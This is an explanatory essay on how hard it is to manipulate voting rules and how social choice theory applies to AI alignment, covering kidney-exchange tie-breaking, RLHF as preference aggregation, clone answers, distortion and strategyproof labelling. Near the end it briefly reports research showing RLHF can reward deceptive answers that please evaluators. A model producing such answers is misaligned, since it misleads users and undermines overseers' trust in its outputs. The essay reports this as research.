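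- If the organiser alternates between drawing pairings and questioning voters, manipulation is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve in a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The manipulator has to plan answers against all possible later draws.

Conitzer and Sandholm acknowledge that these proofs, too, require many candidates. The first also requires many exact ties, which are rare in a large electorate. In the second, the manipulator's ballot does not affect the favourite's chance of winning, so the difficulty again lies in computing the odds.

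### Why hard cases may be rare

In 2002, the argument that software agents make manipulation a bigger problem rested only on how easily an expert's strategy can be copied. The 2003 paper added computing power as a reason, and the 2007 article added anonymity. Anonymous voters don't have to worry that a neighbour who knows what they want will see them vote otherwise and think them liars. They can also back a cigar factory over a school without embarrassment.

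The same argument weakens hardness as a defence. An expert who writes one program for thousands of agents doesn't need it to succeed in every election, only in most, and NP-completeness doesn't rule that out. In 2006 Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, made this case against the approach they had helped to build. Their algorithm, Find-Two-Winners, works with any voting rule:

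1. Choose any ballots for the coalition and run the rule. Call the winner w.
2. For each other candidate x in turn, let all members rank x first and w last, and run the rule again.
3. Stop as soon as somebody other than w wins, and report both winners.

With m candidates, the algorithm runs the voting rule at most m times. It finds every candidate the coalition can elect if the election meets two conditions. The first is weak monotonicity: if the coalition can elect x, then w, the winner the algorithm found first, doesn't win when every member ranks x first and w last. The second is that the coalition can elect exactly two candidates. When the algorithm tries the other electable candidate as x, the first condition rules out w and the second rules out everyone else, so x wins.

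In the veto example with weights 10, 2, 2 and 2, the algorithm finds b and c, which is the complete answer. With weights 6, 2, 4 and 4, it also finds b and c but misses a, who can win only with the even split.

The impossibility result follows from this. If 90% of the elections in which the coalition can change the winner meet both conditions, the algorithm succeeds in at least that share of them. So no rule that is fast to run can meet the conditions that often and still make every fast algorithm fail in more than 10% of these elections. The same holds for any other percentage, any number of candidates and any distribution of votes. The strength of the result depends on how often elections meet the conditions.

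Conitzer and Sandholm defend the first condition by asking what a ballot would mean if ranking candidates higher didn't generally help them. A rule that counted only ballots encoding the solution to a difficult factoring problem could be hard to manipulate, but it wouldn't be a satisfactory voting rule. They defend the second condition by arguing that candidates' scores tend to drift apart as the electorate grows, which makes a near tie between two leaders unlikely and a near tie among three much less likely still.

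They checked this with simulations using Condorcet's noise model. For each setting, they drew 1,000 elections that the manipulators could influence and calculated the share that certainly met the conditions. They started with three candidates, one manipulator and voters who rank each pair correctly with probability 0.6. As the number of other voters rose to 400, the share approached 100% for every rule they tested. Results were similar with five manipulators, though the shares were lower in small electorates, where a coalition of five can often elect anyone. With completely random votes (probability 0.5), the share still ended above 70% for each of the common rules.

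With five candidates and one manipulator, the success rate approached 100% for every rule except STV. The STV figure is a weak lower bound, because Conitzer and Sandholm counted an election as a failure whenever the manipulator could change who drops out in two or more rounds, even if the winner stayed the same.

These cases are small enough that a lone manipulator with five candidates could try all 120 ballots, so the simulations provide evidence about the two conditions but little about how the algorithm performs against large coalitions. Large coalitions often fail the second condition, but for a reason that should not reassure the rule's designer. In *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability* (2008), Xia and Conitzer studied rules under which each ballot adds to a list of scores and only the order of the totals matters. They knew of no commonly studied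 rule outside this class.

Under certain assumptions about how the votes arise, a coalition's chance of being able to change the result depends on its size relative to the square root of the number of voters, n (1,000 for a million voters). That chance goes to zero if the coalition grows more slowly than some power of n below ½, while a coalition that grows faster than some power above ½ can almost always succeed. Hard cases therefore have to come mostly from coalitions whose size is close to the square root of n, which *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* examines.

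Manipulating STV, the hardest rule in the 2007 table, also turned out to be manageable for a lone voter. The algorithm by Conitzer and colleagues follows the count round by round. The manipulator has a choice only when their vote could save the candidate about to be eliminated, and a vote used this way stays with that candidate until they are eliminated. The number of branches therefore grows by a factor of at most about 1.62 per candidate. Over ten candidates, that compounds to a factor of less than 123, compared with about 3.6 million possible rankings. Walsh later found that the algorithm often runs quickly even with hundreds of candidates.

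In 2016, Conitzer and Walsh warned in the *Handbook* that NP-hardness results may "lull us into a false sense of security". Walsh had run experiments on veto with weighted coalitions and found hard cases only in rather artificial, closely balanced elections. Under Borda, working out the best ballots for two manipulators is NP-hard, but a simple method that builds the ballots one after another needs at most one manipulator more than the minimum. Mossel and Rácz had also proved a quantitative version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. They showed that if a rule differs substantially from every rule that nobody can manipulate, the share of profiles open to manipulation can shrink only moderately fast as voters and candidates increase. These results leave little reason to choose a rule because manipulating it is hard in the worst case, though they don't prove that every reasonable rule is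 easy to manipulate in practice.

### Other ways out

The 2006 result would not apply to a rule that is itself hard to run, since Find-Two-Winners has to run the rule. But the organiser also has to run the rule to find the winner, and a program that is fast enough for the organiser will usually be fast enough for the manipulators. Conitzer and Sandholm also consider banishing every voter who could have changed the result, so that the winner no longer matters to them. In a contest that ends 7 to 6, this would mean banishing all seven voters on the winning side.

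Randomised rules can remove the incentive to lie. One such rule draws two candidates at random and elects the one the majority prefers. A voter can't do better than rank the two honestly, whichever two are drawn. In the 13-voter election, a would win with probability 2/3 and b with probability 1/3. With ten candidates, however, even a candidate who beats all the others one-on-one would win only one time in five. Drawing a voter at random and electing that voter's favourite can't be manipulated either, but in the 13-voter election c, whom most voters rank last, would win 3 times in 13. Conitzer and Sandholm thought it more promising to combine a little randomness with computational hardness, but left this to future work.

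Electing the middle voter's favourite avoids the lottery, but it is safe from manipulation only if preferences are single-peaked, which the organiser can't count on. Single-peaked preferences also tend to weaken the protection that computational difficulty gives other rules, because several manipulation problems that are NP-complete in general become easy when all voters have such preferences.

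## Applying voting theory to AI alignment

Conitzer came to alignment through moral decisions. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues looked for a general method for AI systems to make moral choices, so that developers wouldn't need separate ad hoc rules for self-driving cars and organ transplants. One approach they considered extends game theory to account for moral considerations. In the trust game, player 1 gives up part of $100, the experimenter triples that amount and gives it to player 2, and player 2 decides how much to return. A player 2 who cared only about money would return nothing, but people usually return some, probably because keeping it all feels wrong. The other approach uses machine learning. People judge a set of dilemmas, and a program learns to predict their judgements from features such as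 the number of lives at stake.

The second approach becomes a voting problem as soon as people disagree. A developer could follow one person or group, use only the values that everyone shares, or model each person's values and use the models' outputs as votes. Conitzer and colleagues also hoped that combining many people's views would give better moral judgements than any one person's, because individual mistakes would cancel out. That hope treats votes as evidence about a correct answer, but a vote between conflicting values looks more like a compromise. The 2017 paper doesn't distinguish between these two views of voting.

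### Breaking ties between kidney patients

A kidney exchange serves patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. The patients swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the swaps that allow the most transplants. Often several solutions are equally good, and most exchanges rank patients by weights set by a committee. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, including Conitzer, derived the weights from the judgements of ordinary people.

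They first asked 100 people which attributes of a patient a policy should and should not consider. Age had the most mentions in favour (80, with 10 against), though the instructions had named it as an example. Health problems linked to behaviour (53 to 5) and other health problems (44 to 9) followed. The researchers gave each of these three attributes two values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. These values combine into eight types of patient, which form 28 pairs. Another 289 people then chose who should get the kidney in each pair, which produced 8,092 comparisons.

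A Bradley-Terry model, fitted by maximum likelihood, turned the comparisons into weights. It gives each patient type i a score p(i) and assumes that people choose i over j with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). The favourite type, a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks, has a score of 1. A similar patient with cancer in remission has a score of 0.24, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker in remission has 0.003.

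The gap between 1 and 0.24 shows how seldom people chose the second patient over the first, and doesn't mean that saving the first is four times as important. Participants also weren't asked whether two patients of one type should come before three of another. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the weights only to break ties. Their algorithm finds the largest possible number of transplants, then chooses the solution with the highest total weight among those with that many transplants.

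They ran 20 simulations of five years each. The original algorithm and the new one both matched about 62% of patients, but the new one matched patients of the most favoured type nearly twice as often as those of the least favoured. Almost all of the difference was among patient-donor pairs whose blood types make them hard to match. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced weights in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, changed the results very little.

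So the order of the types mattered, but their exact scores hardly did. Because every participant judged every pair, Borda would give the same order, as the duplicate example below explains. Freedman and colleagues note that their model is one way to aggregate moral judgements and place it in the tradition that treats votes as estimates of a truth. Their simulations vary the weights but not the voting rule. They advise against using these weights in a real exchange, where patients, donors and surgeons should have a say.

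### Answers that change from day to day

The kidney study asked each person each question once. For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, again including Conitzer, repeated some questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people gave an answer other than their usual one at most 1% of the time in three uncontroversial cases and 12–14% of the time in three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 answered every repeated question the same way each time. Carelessness is an unlikely cause, since the inconsistent answers took longer. People changed their answers most often when a model of their own choices gave the two patients similar scores, which is roughly what a Bradley-Terry model would predict.

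In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, including Conitzer (2025), found that some people changed their way of deciding as well. They analysed 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, these people changed their answer to a repeated case 6–20% of the time, depending on the case. Models trained on an individual's choices had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable.

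Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. If they were getting tired, a developer should trust their earlier answers, but if they were working out what they cared about, the developer should trust the later ones. A developer can't tell which from a record of choices. The participants were all laypeople judging imaginary patients over days, so doctors, or anyone over several years, might behave differently. Still, the results complicate the earlier work on elicitation, which measures how many questions an organiser needs to ask when each answer is final.

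### Five decisions for a developer

Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model that gives every possible answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. All the leading labs use RLHF, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026).

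In December 2023 a workshop in Berkeley brought voting theorists and AI researchers together. Twelve authors developed its discussions into a position paper for ICML, a major machine learning conference. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that fitting one reward model to many people's choices already aggregates their preferences, in a way that is opaque or flawed. A developer who wants to do it deliberately has at least five decisions to make:

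| Decision | Options they discuss | Earlier tool | Does the paper make the link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives feedback? | A representative sample, elected representatives, delegates | Choosing which voters to ask | No |
| In what form? | Comparisons, rankings, ratings, free text | Elicitation and communication costs | Yes, citing Conitzer and Sandholm |
| Over which options? | Single answers, short lists, lotteries over answers | Randomised voting rules | Yes, but not to Conitzer's own work on them |
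| Combined how? | Any rule for merging rankings or ratings | Comparing rules; noise models | Yes for the first, no for the second |
| With which properties? | Independence of clones, resistance to strategic feedback, equal treatment of voters | Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem; electing the middle voter's favourite | Yes |

Where the last column is "no", the connection is an inference from the earlier papers. The first connection is loose, because a developer with millions of users can't require a result that matches a full count and has to use a sample. To choose the sample, Conitzer and colleagues point to methods for selecting citizens' assemblies.

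Feedback should take a form that is natural to give, informative, and usable in training. Asking people to sort answers alphabetically, for example, would produce feedback that is easy to give and usable but provides no information about their values. The options are harder to define than in an election because any text could be an answer. On a controversial question, choosing an answer by lottery or listing several may be fairer than always giving the same one.

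The paper shows that the choice of rule matters with an election of 23 voters and three candidates in which Borda, STV and ranked pairs each elect a different candidate. It illustrates strategic feedback with three people who rate an answer from 0 to 10 and whose honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. If the developer uses the average, the first person can lower it from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. The median stays at 6 whatever that person reports, and it resists manipulation under the same single-peaked condition as electing the middle voter's favourite. The paper doesn't suggest relying on manipulation being hard to compute.

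### Where in training to hold the vote

Conitzer and colleagues propose several points at which a developer could put an explicit voting rule:

- **Before fitting the reward model.** Several people rank the same answers, a voting rule merges their rankings, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking.
- **Between the reward model and the final training.** The reward model predicts how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. The developer simulates a representative population and merges its predicted ratings into one reward.
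- **In place of reinforcement learning.** Simulated people vote on a set of answers, and the language model learns to imitate the winners.
- **When a user asks a question.** The model drafts many answers, simulated people vote, and the user sees the winner.

The last three carry out the 2017 idea of letting models of people vote. They let a developer represent groups that few of the paid evaluators belong to, but only if those groups are simulated accurately. The first needs no simulation, but it needs several people to judge the same answers.

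### How a duplicate answer changes the winner

Suppose the candidates in the 13-voter election are three answers from a chatbot, and a developer fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to every voter's comparison of every pair. The reward r(x) is the logarithm of the score p(x). The slope of the votes' log-probability with respect to r(x) is the number of comparisons x won minus the number the model predicts. At the best fit, this slope is zero for every answer, so predicted and actual wins are equal. A higher reward means more predicted wins, so the model ranks answers by their actual wins, which are their Borda points when every voter judges every pair. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying identity to Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

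Answer a has 17 wins, b has 16 and c has 6. Now add d, which is b with a spelling mistake, and suppose that everyone ranks it just below b:

| | a | b | c | d | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without d | 17 | 16 | 6 | – | a |
| Wins with d | 24 | 29 | 9 | 16 | b |

Nobody has changed their mind about a and b, so a still wins that comparison 7 to 6. But b now also beats a flawed copy of itself 13 to 0. The model gives each answer only one score, so it fits that result partly by raising b's score relative to all the other answers. The predicted chance that a person prefers b to a rises from 47% to 61%.

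A voting rule is independent of clones if adding a near copy of one candidate never changes whether any other candidate wins. Borda and plurality both fail this test, though under plurality the copy usually hurts the original by splitting its vote. Conitzer and colleagues consider the property important for chatbots because a model often produces several versions of the same answer. Conitzer has since co-written *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025), on how far such properties stop people from swinging an election by nominating extra candidates.

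STV still elects a in the example, because d has no first-place votes and is eliminated immediately. This also puts d last, below c, although 10 of the 13 voters prefer d to c. That would be harmless in an election, but a reward model needs to score every answer. Ranked pairs gives a, b, d, c and avoids both problems. So does the shortcut of replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues say many developers already do this. With this shortcut, the ranking follows Copeland's rule, with three wins for a, two for b, one for d and none for c, but a 7–6 result counts as much as a 13–0 one.

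Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard fit is sensitive to near copies and proposed giving less weight to answers that resemble others. A near copy then has only a small effect, provided that people's choices change gradually as answers become less alike. The spelling mistake breaks this condition because all 13 voters spot it. Even if b and d each had half the usual weight, b would still come out ahead of a.

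The standard fit also treats disagreement as noise. It assumes a single scale of quality that everyone perceives imperfectly, so a 7–6 split means that a and b are about equally good. The same split could come from two camps with firm and opposite views, but the model doesn't distinguish this case from the first. It applies the evidence view of voting to questions where that view may not hold.

### Lost welfare and strategic labellers

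In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the reward model as the preferences of a "mythical user" and examine how well real users fare when a method serves that user. In their model, each person values each answer between 0 and 1, and β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value a method achieves.

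If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2. When β is 5, a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time, yet no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best average. For large β, the distortion of RLHF is at least about twice the β/2 minimum. Training normally must also keep the model close to its original behaviour, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

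Nash learning from human feedback has the lowest possible distortion for large β, with or without that restriction. It uses no reward score and looks for a model whose answers people would prefer at least half the time to those of any rival model. Without the restriction, it always gives answer a in the example with the duplicate, because a beats every other answer by majority. If the majorities form a cycle, it mixes several answers. The distortion results are worst-case, like the hardness proofs for manipulation, and don't measure how much users of current chatbots lose.

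Labellers may also misreport their preferences to get a result they prefer. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, constructed a case in which a single labeller ruins the result for everyone by exaggerating a preference about a feature that no one cares about. They also proved that if no labeller can ever gain by misreporting, then with k labellers the method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. The proof recasts RLHF as an election and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which leaves only methods that follow one fixed labeller or choose between two fixed options.

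Their alternative estimates each labeller's reward separately and takes the median for each feature. Under some assumptions, chiefly that the model can adjust each feature independently, labellers gain less from lying as each of them makes more comparisons. This extends the 2024 paper's median argument from a single rating to many features.

Other researchers avoid a single compromise. Halpern and colleagues survey proposals to train a reward model for each group of people, to show users several answers, or to adapt the model to each user. The 2024 paper compares this to a dinner party that splits between two restaurants. It also warns that a government may need one system for everybody, and that separate systems with different goals could conflict. Personal models may also reinforce what their users already believe.

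### Objections

Arrow proved in 1951 that a voting method must be a dictatorship if it turns any set of individual rankings into one collective ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and orders any two candidates only by how voters rank those two. This seems to rule out the whole project, but Conitzer and colleagues reply that one should relax the last condition, which makes many methods available. Relaxing it does allow reversals like the one in the duplicate example, where adding d reverses a and b. But ranked pairs and STV, which also violate the condition, are at least independent of clones.

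Another impossibility result, from Procaccia and colleagues, shows that even with two people, two answers and unlimited comparison data, no method can always recover the average of the two people's rewards. Asking each person for two comparisons instead of one helps. According to Halpern and colleagues, this can be enough to work out how preferences vary across the population, but only under certain assumptions about the structure of those preferences.

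Some critics think preferences are the wrong thing to aggregate. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes "thick models of value" instead, and the stability studies show that a choice alone reveals little about a person's reasons. People can also prefer answers that harm them. *RLHS* (2025) describes how RLHF can reward inaccurate or deceptive answers that please the evaluator at the time.

Social choice theory can handle other inputs, such as judgements about facts. One proposal in the 2024 paper is to treat ethical principles as the voters, with each principle ranking the answers. People would still disagree about which principles to include, so their views would still need to be aggregated. The reply is weaker against deception, because no voting rule can recover information that none of the votes contain.

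The hardest objection to answer is that a fair target is of little use if the trained model misses it. A reward model must generalise from few comparisons, and Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple one that adds up weighted features can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a way of fitting such models that makes fewer of these errors. Further training can then concentrate on a few high-scoring answers and amplify majority views.

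Holding the vote when a user asks a question avoids some of this, since the winning answer goes straight to the user. But the language model still writes the candidate answers, and other models simulate the voters. A better voting rule won't help if the model never drafts the answer people would have chosen, or if the simulated votes don't reflect what people want.
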